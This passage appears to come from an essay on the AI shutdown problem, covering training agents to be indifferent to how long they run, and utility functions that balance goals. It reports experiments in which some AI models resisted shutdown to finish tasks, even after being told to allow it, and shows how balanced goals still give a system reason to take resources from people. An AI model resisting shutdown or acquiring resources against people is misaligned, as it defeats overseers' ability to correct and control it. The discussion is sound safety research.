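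Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent on a grid has two steps, and a button would give it three more. An ordinary agent presses the button if it can then reach more coins. An agent trained with the method presses it half the time, even if pressing it would yield a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss.

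Thornley replies that agents in the real world can still make long-term investments. If an agent can make $1 now or $3 later, and will probably still be running later, it adds up what each option yields across the possible running times. The total is $2 for the first option and $3 for the second, so it invests. This answers only part of the objection, because the agent still won't give up any value to keep running, even when its user would want it to.

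Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback. He discusses tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of 13 models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time to finish a set of maths problems. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, though Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

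Clear instructions work on models disposed to follow them, but Cullen and colleagues intend their method for agents whose goals have turned out wrong and which may disregard instructions. Thornley expects it to be easier to train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs than to give it good values, because a developer can always see how long a run lasted. The experiments don't compare these two kinds of training.

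### Balance without a cycle

An AI system can care about several things without having cycles or gaps in its preferences. Suppose it has 100 units of resources to divide between two projects, with x units for one and y for the other.

| Units for x and y | x + 0.9y | √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 and 50 | 95 | 14.1 |
| 0 and 100 | 90 | 10 |

Suppose a system divides a fixed number of units between two projects, giving x to the first and y to the second. If it maximises x + 0.9y, it puts everything into the first project, although it values the second almost as much. If it maximises √x + √y, it splits the units evenly, because each extra unit adds less to a project that already has many. In both cases the system can rank every possible split, and its preferences are transitive. It goes to an extreme in the first case because a unit of x is always worth more to it than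 a unit of y, however lopsided the split.

Eckersley would reply that a formula like this doesn't avoid the moral conflict between the four worlds. A system whose score rises without limit as total welfare rises will eventually prefer an enormous number of lives barely worth living to a smaller number of excellent ones. That is a reason to doubt that any formula captures morality, but it doesn't show that a system needs cyclic preferences to balance its aims.

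A system that balances its goals can also be unsafe. The system that splits its units evenly would score 20 instead of 14.1 if it had 200 units, so it has a reason to acquire more. Giving it a third aim, such as leaving resources to people, only reduces the problem. Suppose people hold all 100 units, and the system maximises √x + √y + √z, where z is what people have left. It scores 10 if it takes nothing and 17.3 if it takes two-thirds.

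A designer could cap the system's goals, for example by counting only the first 50 units for each project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even limited goals can cause trouble, because a system built to make exactly a million paperclips can never rule out a counting error. Eckersley thinks a designer could probably prevent this by rounding off the system's estimate of its chance of success, or by adding a small penalty for each extra action. Neither change would stop the system from taking its first 100 units from people.
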